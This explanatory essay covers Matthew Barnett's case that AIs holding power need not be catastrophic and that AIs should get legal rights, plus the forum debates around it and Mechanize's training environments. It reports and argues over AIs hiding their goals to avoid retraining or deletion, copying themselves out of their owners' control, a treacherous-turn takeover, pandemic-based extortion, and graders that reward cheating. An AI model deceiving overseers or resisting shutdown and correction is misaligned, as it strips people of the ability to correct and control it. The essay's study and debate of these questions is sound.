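# Matthew Barnett, Mechanize and the case against fearing AI with different values

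## The standard argument for AI risk and Barnett's first objections, 2023 to April 2024

Matthew Barnett writes about the future of artificial intelligence. He was a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that measures and forecasts AI progress, and in 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Since 2023 he has argued that AIs could come to hold most of the power in the world without this being a catastrophe. He made the case mostly on two discussion sites: LessWrong, where much of the early worry about AI took shape, and the EA Forum, the meeting place of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of his readers there held the opposite view, and his posts make most sense as replies to it. Their argument usually runs like this:

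1. Companies will build AIs far more capable than humans, and these AIs will pursue goals.
2. The goals will differ from ours, because nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal reliably. An AI with goals of its own that humans do not share is an *unaligned* AI, and *alignment* is the work of getting AIs to try to do what people want.
3. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody around who can switch you off. Unaligned AIs therefore have a reason to seize power, and once they are strong enough they will succeed.
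4. The AIs then remake the world to suit themselves, and almost everything of value is lost.

Barnett accepts much of this argument. He expects AIs to become vastly smarter than people and collectively able to defeat humanity in a fight. He expects them to have goals, and thinks it highly plausible that their values will differ substantially from ours. He even considers an AI takeover very likely whether or not alignment succeeds, if "takeover" includes AIs gaining most of the power by lawful and voluntary means. He disagrees with step 3, because he doubts that AIs will take power by force or act as one bloc against humans, and with step 4, because he doubts that AIs would necessarily destroy what is valuable if they held power.

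Barnett already held this view in 2023. In a comment that year, he described AIs that gain legal rights and that people hire to run society "fair and square", and added, "A peaceful AI takeover would be good, IMO." He later quoted this comment to show how little his position had changed. He has also conceded that he used the word "disempowerment" too loosely in those years, without distinguishing violent from peaceful disempowerment.

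### The dispute over value misspecification

Barnett (2023) challenged step 2 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a LessWrong post from October of that year. He asked whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, should have changed the minds of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. All three were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers had long argued that alignment is extremely hard.

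MIRI's older writing often describes machines that follow the letter of an instruction and miss its meaning. In one Yudkowsky essay, you wish for your mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse sets it to fill a cauldron. He called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Soares had warned a year earlier, in *The Value Learning Problem*, that the fit between human intentions and a formal specification of them "could be poor".

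Barnett's reading of this history distinguishes three things. An AI *understands* human values if it can predict what people would approve of, though it might still lie about them or stay silent. People have *specified* human values when they have a function they can consult that rates any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would. An AI *cares* about human values when it acts to promote them. Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected both specifying and caring to be hard, and that GPT-4 had made specifying look much easier. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant. He thought people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He put a notice at the top of the post saying that he was not accusing MIRI of expecting AIs to lack understanding of human values.

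Yudkowsky answered that Barnett had the argument wrong. He said he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what humans would give a thumbs-up. He said the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions, and the complexity of human values mattered because it made that something large and intricate. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real component but aren't the reason nobody has built one.

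Bensinger made the same point with an example. "Dial a random number and ask whoever answers what's good" is also a short, usable specification of human values, he said, and nobody thinks it solves any of the alignment problem. He also argued that training an AI for competence corrects its beliefs but leaves its preferences to chance, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) reprinted in *AI #33: Cool New Interpretability Paper*, an issue of his weekly newsletter. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because an AI that reasons badly about chemistry will tend to reason badly about economics too. But an AI that cares nothing for human welfare can predict the stars just as well as one that cares about it.

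Soares saw a different difficulty. In the comments under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he denied that ordinary people, or GPT-4, can directly single out what is "robustly worth optimizing for", at least in a form fit to hand to a superintelligence. When Barnett pressed him for a prediction, Soares said that a model whose training data stops at 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, will not come up with the indirect schemes that alignment researchers later devised, such as having the machine work out what people would want after long reflection.

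A function good enough for conversation might still fail in that role. If it scores every outcome at its true value plus some error, a machine that picks the best of ten ordinary outcomes will seldom go far wrong, but one that searches billions of strange outcomes may well settle on one whose score is nearly all error. Mowshowitz argued along these lines that GPT-4's answers naturally looked like common sense because its training rewarded answers that human raters liked, and that the old genie problem would return as systems optimised harder. He still counted GPT-4's good behaviour as some evidence for Barnett's side, since everyone would have counted bad behaviour as evidence against it.

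Barnett has a decent case about the history. Soares said outright in his talk that the broom's trouble starts with an objective that leaves out things Mickey cares about, and Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected language ability on the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. But the old texts can be read either way. Soares pointed out in the thread that an abstract of his value learning paper also warned that a machine smart enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. The history also settles little about the danger, because Barnett himself wrote in the comments that getting an AI to care, which researchers call inner alignment, was unsolved. He thought a complete solution would probably require working out what a network is doing from its internal machinery, and he did not believe anyone was close to that.

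A year later he called his own wording careless and restated the point more simply. Around 2015, many people on LessWrong imagined that a general AI would pursue a subtly flawed goal to its literal extreme. Language models, which he regards as general AIs, mostly do what the user intended.

### What an aligned AI would be for

Barnett (2023) argued in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, posted on the EA Forum on 30 December, that even full success at alignment might be worth less than its advocates suppose. In practice, he argued, an aligned AI does what its owner wants, and owners mostly want things for themselves, their families and their friends. He therefore objected to talk of aligning AI with "human values" as though that meant benevolence.

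As evidence, Barnett cited American government figures for 2019, in which gifts and charity made up 3.1% of the typical household's spending. He treated this as a sign of what people do with money, not as a full measure of their altruism, and he expected aligned AI to have roughly the same effect as giving people a great deal more money. He noted that people today are many times richer than their ancestors but have not become selfless. Most of them eat meat while disliking the suffering behind it, because giving it up would be a sacrifice. He expected the same conflict over AI. If a capacity to suffer turned out to make AIs more productive or cheaper to train, owners would have a selfish reason to create suffering on a vast scale. He also argued that competition would not favour kinder AIs, because employers hire workers to work for them, and a worker who served all sentient life would have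 trouble finding a job.

Barnett concluded that the moral value of alignment was uncertain and might even be negative, while allowing that unaligned AIs could have preferences we would find even worse. One objection is that selfish wants run out, so once everyone is immensely rich, the few people with large moral projects might direct most of the spending. Barnett replied that he saw no clear sign of wants running out so far, since it is not obvious that people now give away a larger share of their income than their poorer ancestors did. That is a fair point, but a few centuries of growth are weak evidence about a civilisation with the resources of many stars.

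The post bears on step 4, the claim that "almost everything of value is lost." That claim compares a future under unaligned AIs with a future under humans, and the loss is smaller if the human future would have been mostly private consumption. Barnett developed this comparison in February 2024 on *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a page of short posts he had opened on the EA Forum in 2020. He wrote that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody behind, whereas AIs that replaced humans would still be there. Anyone who considers the two disasters equally bad needs a further premise about what the AIs' lives and values are worth.

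### The quick take of April 2024

On 25 April 2024 Barnett set out his main disagreements in a single post on that page. He said he was mostly stating his views without arguing for them at length.

He began with the *treacherous turn*, the usual story of how step 3 comes about, in which a very smart unaligned AI pretends to be nice while it is weak, takes over the world by surprise once it is strong, and then reshapes it without constraint. Barnett thought it more likely that no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments and institutions by surprise. This fits with his belief that AIs together could defeat humanity, because he does not expect them all to be on the same side. He thought unaligned AIs would instead campaign for legal rights. With legal standing they could take jobs and trade their labour for property, and since trade can leave both parties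 better off, humans might well gain from living alongside AIs with different goals.

Barnett compared AIs with genetically engineered humans to show that his argument did not depend on AI staying stupid. Such people would presumably be smarter than the rest of us, and better at persuasion and deceit. That does not mean they would try to overthrow the government, and Barnett expects they would mostly work within existing institutions.

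The comparison shows that greater intelligence does not by itself turn a group into revolutionaries. It shows less about AIs, because engineered people would still have human drives and childhoods. Barnett's answer is that AIs learn from human writing and so will largely share our social and moral concepts, but Yudkowsky had already granted that AIs would have those concepts. The example can also support the case for risk. In a separate comment, Barnett himself imagined engineered humans who turn out, by accident, to be psychopaths and who could conceivably coordinate a genocide. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another writer on the forum, replied to the quick take that he too found a treacherous turn at global scale fairly unlikely, but not out of the question, which he thought was enough to justify serious work on guarding against it.

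Barnett next claimed that alignment "will probably be somewhat easy", which he had taken care not to argue six months earlier. His evidence was again GPT-4, which he had spent dozens of hours testing and judged "substantially more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans". It reasoned sensibly even about bizarre thought experiments that almost certainly did not appear in its training data. He considered whether the model was lying, or predicted human morality without caring about it, and found both less plausible than the simple explanation that good behaviour generalises. But GPT-4 would give the same polite and thoughtful answers under all of these hypotheses, so dozens of hours of conversation do little to show which is right. The evidence also dates from early 2024 and came from a system that mainly answered questions and had few chances to act on its own.

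For AIs smarter than GPT-4, he argued that checking work is usually easier than producing it. Humans should therefore be able to tell whether a slightly smarter AI is behaving badly, and reward or penalise it accordingly during training. That AI can then help to check a smarter one, and so on, with no obvious point at which the process must fail.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that someone had tried this, and that if the argument worked, GPT-2 should be able to oversee GPT-4 through a chain of intermediate-sized models. He was referring to an experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023). In this kind of study, researchers train a weak model on correct answers, have it label new examples, and train a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compare the stronger model with the same model trained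 on correct answers instead. The closer the two perform, the further the stronger model has surpassed the weak one.

On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the teacher and the student, with each model teaching the next. Accuracy kept climbing as the gap between teacher and student widened, whereas it had levelled off without the intermediate models. But they concluded that the simple version of this method "will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors". Greenblatt added that he believed chess was the only task where the chain had helped. It had not helped with reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers by how much people would prefer them. That failure is damaging for Barnett because he wanted each model to score a smarter system's answers.

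The result counts against the idea that such a chain works automatically. It is weaker evidence about a chain that starts from a capable overseer, because a model of GPT-2's class can hardly reason about what a person would want. Greenblatt allowed that the scheme might work if every model in the chain reasoned carefully about what humans would want if they knew more, and graded accordingly. He did not think GPT-4 was aligned or capable enough to do so, and he expected the scheme to fail even with models that were. Barnett's principle that checking is easier than producing covers only the ability to judge. Each model in the chain must also be willing to judge honestly, which brings back the question of whether an AI cares. Researchers were still working on the narrower question of ability two years later. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models trained on a weaker model's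 preferences in cases where the preferences differ from those in training.

Barnett's last empirical claim, about politics, was that societies overregulate most technologies. He found it hard to name even one that was clearly underregulated. He therefore rejected one reason to campaign for AI regulation now, the belief that society would otherwise regulate too little. He expected a strong response to AI without any help from effective altruists, and he thought further campaigning would push regulation past the best level.

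Greenblatt named synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Barnett asked why he thought those needed more regulation. Barnett's argument is weak here because the high rate of overregulation is his impression, and he offered no count to support it. Even a count might not settle much, since the average across all technologies is a poor guide to the few that can start a pandemic.

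Greenblatt's other example was AI itself. He estimated a chance of around 3% that someone would build, within that year, an AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. He argued that a foreign power that stole such a system would do grave harm to American interests. In his view, this alone justified rules requiring very high security at AI companies, even for someone who, like Barnett, expected alignment to be easy.

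## The case for giving AIs legal rights, December 2024 to February 2025

Barnett had predicted in his quick take that unaligned AIs would campaign for legal rights. Over the following winter, he argued in three EA Forum posts that people should grant those rights. The first post made the practical case that rights for AIs would make humans safer, and the other two made a moral case.

### The practical argument

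In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expected AI agents with their own goals to appear within about a decade, before AIs became overwhelmingly more capable than people. The first such agents would therefore be unable to take over the world by force. Their owners could modify them or switch them off at any moment, which would end their pursuit of those goals. Barnett argued that an agent in this position would want to get free, either by copying itself to computers outside its owner's control or by persuading people to give it legal freedoms.

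If owners delete or retrain every AI that admits to unwanted goals, an AI with such goals has good reason to hide them. Humans then watch more closely and AIs learn to deceive better, in what Barnett called "a perpetual arms race of mistrust". An AI that can own property and make contracts can instead pursue its goals openly, by working and buying what it needs, and it has something to lose if it breaks the law. Barnett added that giving AIs these rights would do little harm if alignment turned out to be easy, since an aligned AI could give its income to the people it cared about.

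He credited much of this to Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Barnett (2024) had linked to a draft of their paper that August, remarking that it matched many of his own thoughts. In the published version, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat humans and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. The units are arbitrary:

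| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, it yields 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Threatening AIs with punishment does not help, because an unaligned AI already expects to be deleted.

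A right not to be shut down does not reliably help on its own either. Humans still put the AI to work for them but treat it less badly, in effect giving it part of the 5,000. The AI will obey if it gets more than the 1,000 it could expect from a fight, and humans will prefer this to leaving the AI alone if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold when there is 5,000 to divide, but not if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999. The AI also has reason to doubt that humans will keep their word, since everything it gains under this arrangement is a loss to them.

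Trade is different because both sides gain. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an exchange under an enforceable contract is worth 3 to each party. They can repeat the exchange, but an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking. Ordinary courts can enforce bargains of this size, but they could not enforce a grand treaty between humans and AIs because there might be no courts left after a breach.

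This result is neat but limited, because attacking is still the best reply to an attack: a payoff of 1,000 still beats nothing. Contract rights therefore add a stable peaceful outcome without removing the violent one, and each side has to believe that the other will choose peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the rights are "not a panacea". They also confine the argument mainly to AIs of moderate power, which would have some chance against humanity but wouldn't be certain to win. Whether trade would survive a much larger gap in power became a separate dispute.

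Barnett did not want to give every right to any AI that asked, and he thought 2024's language models did not qualify because they had no stable goals that legal threats or promises could affect. He also said that rights could be combined with *AI control*, which means designing safeguards that stop even an unaligned AI from escaping or doing serious damage. Ryan Greenblatt and his colleague Buck Shlegeris work on such safeguards.

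Shlegeris joined the discussion in June 2025 and proposed treating AIs somewhat as a bank treats its tellers, by paying them and taking precautions against theft. Barnett did not object to paying them, but thought a promise of payment was worth little without legal rights. He asked readers to imagine that aliens had created them in a laboratory and promised that, if they admitted to having the wrong goals, they would be put in cryogenic storage and compensated afterward. Few people would confess on those terms. Shlegeris agreed that legal enforcement would help, but said the difference was one of degree, because any deal carries some risk that the other party won't pay, and a government that grants rights to AIs can later take them away.

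### The exchange with Steven Byrnes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought Barnett had confused a symptom with its cause. He wrote that we could also stop burglars from sneaking around by giving them our money. If the law forbids AIs to own property, an AI that wants property will look for a way around the law. Even if the law allows AIs to own property, an AI that would profit from releasing a pandemic will look for a way around the law against that. An AI will look for ways to cross any legal line if it gains by doing so, so the arms race of mistrust is no argument for drawing the line in one place rather than another.

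Barnett replied that people also want different things and mostly manage to live together. He used the field's standard example of an unaligned AI, one that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. He argued that if it were about as capable as a human, theft and violence would be poor ways to get paperclips, because it could make none while locked up or switched off. With the right to own property and trade, it could buy or manufacture them openly. He granted that this would not work on an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but he thought such AIs would be rare.

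He also used Fearon (1995), *Rationalist explanations for war*, to argue that different values are not enough to cause violence. Fearon argued that there is nearly always a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, because fighting is destructive and risky. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, the stronger has a 70% chance of winning it, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. The stronger can expect 60 from war and the weaker 20, so both are better off with any division that gives the stronger between 60 and 80. In his account, rational states miss such bargains and go to war either because they hide their strength and resolve from each other or because they cannot commit to keeping the bargain.

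Byrnes replied that an AI can do better than honest trade. He imagined one that shares a contract with some humans who are managing their part of it badly. If they fell ill and died, the AI could expect to double its wealth, so it considers secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. Byrnes did not say what the AI would lose if caught. If it would lose everything, it has a 60% chance of doubling its wealth and a 40% chance of ending up with nothing, which averages to 1.2 times its current wealth. On these assumptions, the AI would gain on average from the crime as long as the chance of capture was below 50%, or below 90% if the crime multiplied its wealth by ten.

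This sum leaves out the AI's future earnings. Suppose the AI also expects to earn as much from honest work as it already owns, and would lose this income too if caught. Honesty is then worth 2, while the crime is worth 60% of 3, or 1.8, so the same 40% chance of capture now deters it. This is the strongest argument for Barnett's proposal, since an AI with no rights has no such income to lose. But it works only if the AI's lawful future is valuable enough, which depends on what AIs can earn, and if the police are good enough.

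Byrnes pointed out that the bargain Fearon's theory suggests would be extortion here, with the AI offering not to release the pandemic if humans pay it. An AI that could profit from releasing a pandemic secretly may be unable to threaten one publicly, and if people did pay, it or another AI could demand much more five minutes later. He extended the point to AIs as a group, arguing that if they care nothing for humans and could jointly take everything, humans must pay them not to, on terms that get worse as the AIs get stronger. In the end the AIs might offer humans a painless death in return for not resisting, which would still leave both sides better off than a fight.

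Byrnes is right that this is compatible with Fearon's theory, in which some bargain exists that both sides prefer to war, but it need not be fair. Fearon's two reasons why bargaining can fail also apply here. An AI that hides its goals has private information, and a promise is hard to rely on if one side will later be far stronger. Salib and Goldstein cite Fearon on the second problem, which can tempt one side to attack a rising rival before the rival overtakes it, but they think the growing gains from trade can outweigh this temptation.

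Barnett addressed extortion only briefly. He said it might happen, but he did not think it would leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because the economy would grow so much that people could still retire comfortably. This is a low bar, since someone deciding whether to grant rights to unaligned AIs would also want to compare the result with a world where people had waited and built aligned ones.

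In his longer reply, he argued that people seldom plot against each other because plotting seldom works, and that it seldom works because societies have learned by trial and error to punish it. Groups adopted contract law and property rights because they helped, and people only later came to feel that they ought to respect them. He expected AIs facing similar problems to adopt similar norms. When cheating starts to work, it spreads, as it did when students got access to ChatGPT, and institutions then change the rules until it stops working. On this view, good rules remove the incentive to do harm, whatever the agent's values.

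Byrnes thought this had the psychology backwards. He argued that most people never consider theft or murder because they care very much about looking good to those they respect, a drive he takes to be innate. By his account, about 99% of people enforce norms on the other 1%, even when doing so disadvantages them. Among AIs without the drive, the proportions would be reversed, and the police, judges and tax inspectors would be looking for their own chances to cheat. Another commenter, aogara, asked whether corporations and states aren't already about that ruthless, yet largely kept in check. Byrnes answered that they are still run by humans, who need breathable air.

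Neither man could point to a society of AIs as evidence, but Barnett's own example gives his argument little support. Many students began cheating as soon as it benefited them, and the remedy he suggested, supervised work in class, needs a supervisor who isn't cheating too. His argument still supports a more modest claim, that rights remove one motive for deception and give an AI something to lose. Those benefits are worth having if humans, or AIs they can trust, still enforce the rules.

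### The moral argument

Barnett (2025) argued in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, a January post, that AIs might deserve rights, which would make granting them more than a bribe to dangerous machines. He first distinguished two meanings of "human disempowerment". In *violent* disempowerment, AIs take power by force or theft. In *peaceful* disempowerment, humans lose most of their share of wealth, influence and decisions through law and trade, but keep their lives, rights and property. A future in which AIs later poisoned the atmosphere or took everyone's savings would not count as peaceful.

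Barnett illustrated the peaceful kind with a comparison borrowed from another writer, Beren Millidge. Landowning aristocrats dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution, and within a century or two they hardly mattered. Many still did well. Some invested in industry, and even those who didn't could live better than before, since most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Barnett thought people might likewise lose their dominance but live more comfortably, though how they would live once machines did all the work is a separate question. The comparison also depends on which aristocrats are chosen, since those in Britain kept their estates under a legal system their own class had shaped, while those in Russia lost theirs in 1917.

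His central moral claim was that a mind's *substrate*, what it is made of, should not decide whether it deserves freedom. We let children grow up, acquire legal rights and sometimes become powerful. If an AI has the mental capacities that we think entitle a human adult to freedom, Barnett saw no good reason to deny it freedom. Schwitzgebel and Garza had already defended AI rights on similar lines in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, arguing that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. Barnett leans towards *preference utilitarianism*, the view that an act is right to the extent that it satisfies preferences, whoever holds them. On that view, an AI with rich and coherent preferences deserves moral consideration even if it has no pleasures or pains like ours.

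He then asked readers to imagine people applying the usual talk of alignment to genetically engineered humans. The parents want a child who is not only peaceful and law-abiding but also exists to serve them. If the child develops a harmless wish, such as collecting paperclips, they call it misaligned and have it replaced or brainwashed. Most of us would be horrified, and apart from substrate, Barnett could find no difference between this case and AI that would justify a different reaction.

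The example shows that a difference in goals is, on its own, a poor reason to destroy a being that matters morally. Barnett acknowledged that it doesn't show the being is safe to live with. He favoured extending freedoms to AIs cautiously and step by step, because we have long experience of how children turn out and none of how advanced AIs do.

Barnett's own preference utilitarianism also supports a counterargument. Kaspar Brandner, another forum commenter, had pointed out in December that most people probably want their human descendants to control the future. A preference utilitarian has to count that wish without requiring a justification. Barnett replied to Brandner's worries about wealth and population but not to this point.

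### Consciousness, training and wages

Guillaume Corlouer objected in the comments on Barnett's post that an AI might be clever and able to plan, yet have no experiences. If so, its preferences might not matter in themselves, and giving it autonomy could go very badly. Barnett had argued in the post that consciousness is widespread among animals, which suggests that it serves a useful function and might arise in AIs that perform the same function.

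A month later, in the comments on *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, Barnett (2025) gave a more radical answer. He said he is an *eliminativist* about consciousness, meaning he thinks there is no real boundary between beings that have it and beings that lack it, only abilities such as reasoning and self-awareness. A reader, Alistair Stewart, asked whether a corporation that consistently seeks profit must then matter morally too. Barnett replied that a corporation's apparent preferences come from the people who own and run it. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues, without relying on eliminativism, that a being's autonomy can merit respect even if nothing can go well or badly for it. Corlouer's doubt remains for the many people who think only experience matters. It does not affect the practical argument, because an AI can respond to incentives whether or not it feels anything.

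A commenter, taoroalin, argued that companies train AIs to be helpful and somewhat subservient. If the law gave rights to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, taoroalin said, its maker, Anthropic, could ask it nicely and it would sign them all back. Barnett didn't reply in the thread, but he had told another reader that fine-tuning an AI seems rather like raising a child, and becomes objectionable once the child is a person with settled aims. He also expected some AIs to end up with independent goals anyway, because training failed, an owner died or changed, or someone wanted to create an independent being.

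Preference utilitarianism gives Barnett little help with the remaining case, the AI whose training succeeded, because a servant that wants only to serve has its preferences satisfied. The same would be true of a child engineered to enjoy obedience, and most people would find that child's life disturbing too. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants violates their autonomy. Barnett could use this argument, but it is an objection to how companies make AIs, and granting the AIs rights afterwards does not answer it.

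Lukas Finnveden asked where free AIs would get their money. He argued that most employers would rather use obedient AIs than pay wages to AIs with their own plans. Even if nobody could build obedient AIs, anyone could make more copies, and some would work for the bare cost of running them, which would lower everyone's pay to that level. Finnveden added that the aristocrats' share of wealth shrank because other people earned wages, and he did not see how it could have happened otherwise.

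Barnett saw nothing inherently wrong with subsistence wages, and noted that most freed slaves had started with nothing but their labour. He also thought AIs might earn more than that for a while, because labour today is scarce relative to capital, and for longer if regulation made new AIs expensive to create. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, could hypothetically sell its work for $20 a month and cover its hosting costs, perhaps with something left over.

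The figure proves little, because one copy might earn $20 from a customer, but the next copy can offer the same work for $19, and so on until the price falls to the cost of hosting. Newer models would also undercut it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which Salib and Goldstein cite to show how easily humans can still switch off today's systems.

Finnveden's objection also applies to the practical argument. In the pandemic example, the AI stayed honest because it expected a good income. If competition takes that income away, honesty gets the AI little more than what it already owns, and the crime becomes the better option again. An AI on subsistence wages would still prefer freedom to deletion, but it would have much less to lose than Barnett's paperclip maker, which was supposed to buy paperclips with its earnings.

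### Welfare and rights

In February 2025 Barnett addressed effective altruists who already took the interests of AIs seriously. He thought they had concentrated too much on AI *welfare*, protecting AIs from suffering and abuse, and too little on AI *rights*, the freedom to own property, choose work and make contracts. Adults can protect a child from cruelty, for example, while still making all its decisions. He suspected that this emphasis on welfare came from campaigns for farm animals, where giving pigs more room is a realistic improvement but giving them property is not. Advanced AIs, unlike pigs, will be able to negotiate and sign contracts, so he thought their position would be closer to that of human adults, whose well-being depends largely on running their own lives. He wanted people to work for both AI welfare and AI rights.

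One commenter, bcforstadt, worried that this would shift attention from the most vulnerable AIs to the most powerful, who may need little help. The commenter argued that cheap computing could fill the world with digital minds of every level of ability, and that a right not to be tortured matters more than a right to start a business. Barnett answered that capable agents might also be cheap, and so numerous, and that rights can prevent abuse because an AI that owned its hardware or chose its operator could escape a cruel operator. That is a good answer for AIs able to use such rights. For simpler minds, Barnett's position resembles the ordinary view of animals and small children, whom he thinks we should treat well without giving them economic rights.

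## Mechanize, from its founding in April 2025 to the Google deal of September 2026

On 17 April 2025, two months after Barnett's post on AI welfare and AI rights, he and two colleagues at Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, announced a company called Mechanize. They said it would make simulated workplaces, tests and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy" (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They thought the AI models of the time were too unreliable for most jobs and especially bad at carrying out long plans. They planned to have models learn office work in simulations that included vague assignments, interruptions and dealing with colleagues.

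The founders expected most of the value of AI to come from automating everyday jobs rather than from "geniuses in a data center", the kind of AI that leading companies often promise. Their investors included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub; Daniel Gross, who invests with Friedman; Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; the AI researcher Sholto Douglas; and Marcus Abramovitch.

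They called the potential market "absurdly large". American workers earn around $18 trillion a year, and workers worldwide earn around $60 trillion, which is the income that most people live on. These figures are what employers now pay for human work, and they are a poor guide to what anyone could charge for AI work. Competition between copies of an AI could push the price of its work far below today's wages, as Lukas Finnveden had argued. Much of the gain would then go to whoever buys the work or owns the things that remain scarce.

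### The quarrel over Epoch

Epoch shared the announcement with its followers and wished the founders luck. Many effective altruists were angry. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, called Besiroglu a traitor. Barnett replied that he was still an effective altruist and that such reactions resembled those of a cult.

The critics' more specific complaint was that three of Epoch's people were now using what they had learned there to make AI more capable. Donors worried about AI risk had helped fund Epoch, and it had looked for money and staff on the EA Forum. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wondered whether the new company would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. Another commenter pointed out that in early 2023 Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025, and asked whether it owed some of its donors a refund if its outlook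 had changed since then.

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, answered that he had co-founded Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and that the evidence had made him more sceptical of the risks. On balance he favoured faster development. He worried about concentrated power and a gradual loss of human influence, but not much about a violent takeover. He added that his colleagues held a range of views and that people who disagreed with him also relied on Epoch's work, citing *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid progress.

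The charge of betrayal is weak against Barnett, who had been publishing his disagreements under his own name on the critics' own forum for more than a year. The question about donors is fair, but it concerns Epoch more than the three who left, and the answer depends on what Epoch told donors when it asked for money. Neither complaint settles whether Mechanize would do harm.

One of the company's investors argued in the thread that it wouldn't. He was far more worried about geniuses in a data center than about AI that does economically useful work. Others doubted that anyone could build the useful workers without helping to build the geniuses. Training methods that make a model a better office worker may also make it a better AI researcher, and one commenter thought that any serious attempt to automate the whole economy would greatly speed up the race to superhuman AI. So a lot depended on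 which jobs Mechanize would try to automate first.

### What Mechanize built

Mechanize sells *reinforcement learning environments* to the leading AI companies. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and the training process makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. An environment consists of a task, a simulated computer to do it on and a program that grades the result. Mechanize started with software engineering, where the task might be to add a feature to an existing program or find a bug in it. The company doesn't train models itself or sell anything to the public.

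AI companies wanted many of these environments. Epoch AI traces the demand to OpenAI's o1, a model that learned to reason by practising on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. It also cites a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

The founders thought most environments were too narrow or too shoddy. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, June 2025) argued that AI companies were training models on a small range of specialised tasks, and that the resulting skills broke down outside them. Earlier language models had the same weakness, until GPT-3 showed that training on a vast range of text could produce a model that handled new tasks after a few examples. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, August 2025) compared spending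 a fixed budget on a small number of tasks built by hand with spending it on software that generates many cheaper tasks, which resemble each other and teach the model less. Mechanize chose to build fewer and better tasks.

Mechanize's contracts are confidential, but in May 2026 it published a sample of its methods. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) asks an AI agent to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console from 2001. An emulator is a program that imitates a console closely enough to run its games. The agent has to write it from scratch in the programming language Rust, and it must be able to run in a web browser. The time limit is 24 hours, according to news items on Simplify's *Junior Software Engineer*, a page advertising a job at the company.

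The console has no clock or other source of randomness, so a game that receives the same button presses at the same moments always plays out the same way. The grading relies on this. Mechanize's engineers record the presses that take a player through, for example, the first few levels. The grader feeds these presses to the agent's emulator and to Mesen2, an existing emulator known for its accuracy, and compares the two pictures frame by frame. A small timing error can make the game play out differently on the agent's emulator. Other tests compare the sound and check how the emulator imitates particular parts of the hardware. The gameplay comparison counts most towards the overall score, according to Epoch AI, which republishes results from Mechanize's public leaderboard. Mechanize's announcement gives no scores.

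Yang and colleagues took this care because bad graders are common. Some benchmarks describe a task so poorly that an expert would fail it, and some reject correct answers. OpenAI checked a subset of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a popular coding test, and found faulty tests in nearly 60% of that subset. Other tasks are easy to cheat on, for instance because the solution is still in the project's public history. These faults distort the score in a benchmark, but in a training environment they also shape the model, because a grader that accepts cheating teaches the model to cheat.

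GBA Eval tests one task carefully, and Yang and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of general coding ability. Mesen2 and similar emulators are open source, so a model's training data may include them. The bigger limitation is that the grader needs a correct emulator for comparison. In its founding announcement, Mechanize had promised to simulate long tasks "that lack clear criteria for success", as much office work does. Such tasks often have no correct reference like Mesen2 to check answers against.

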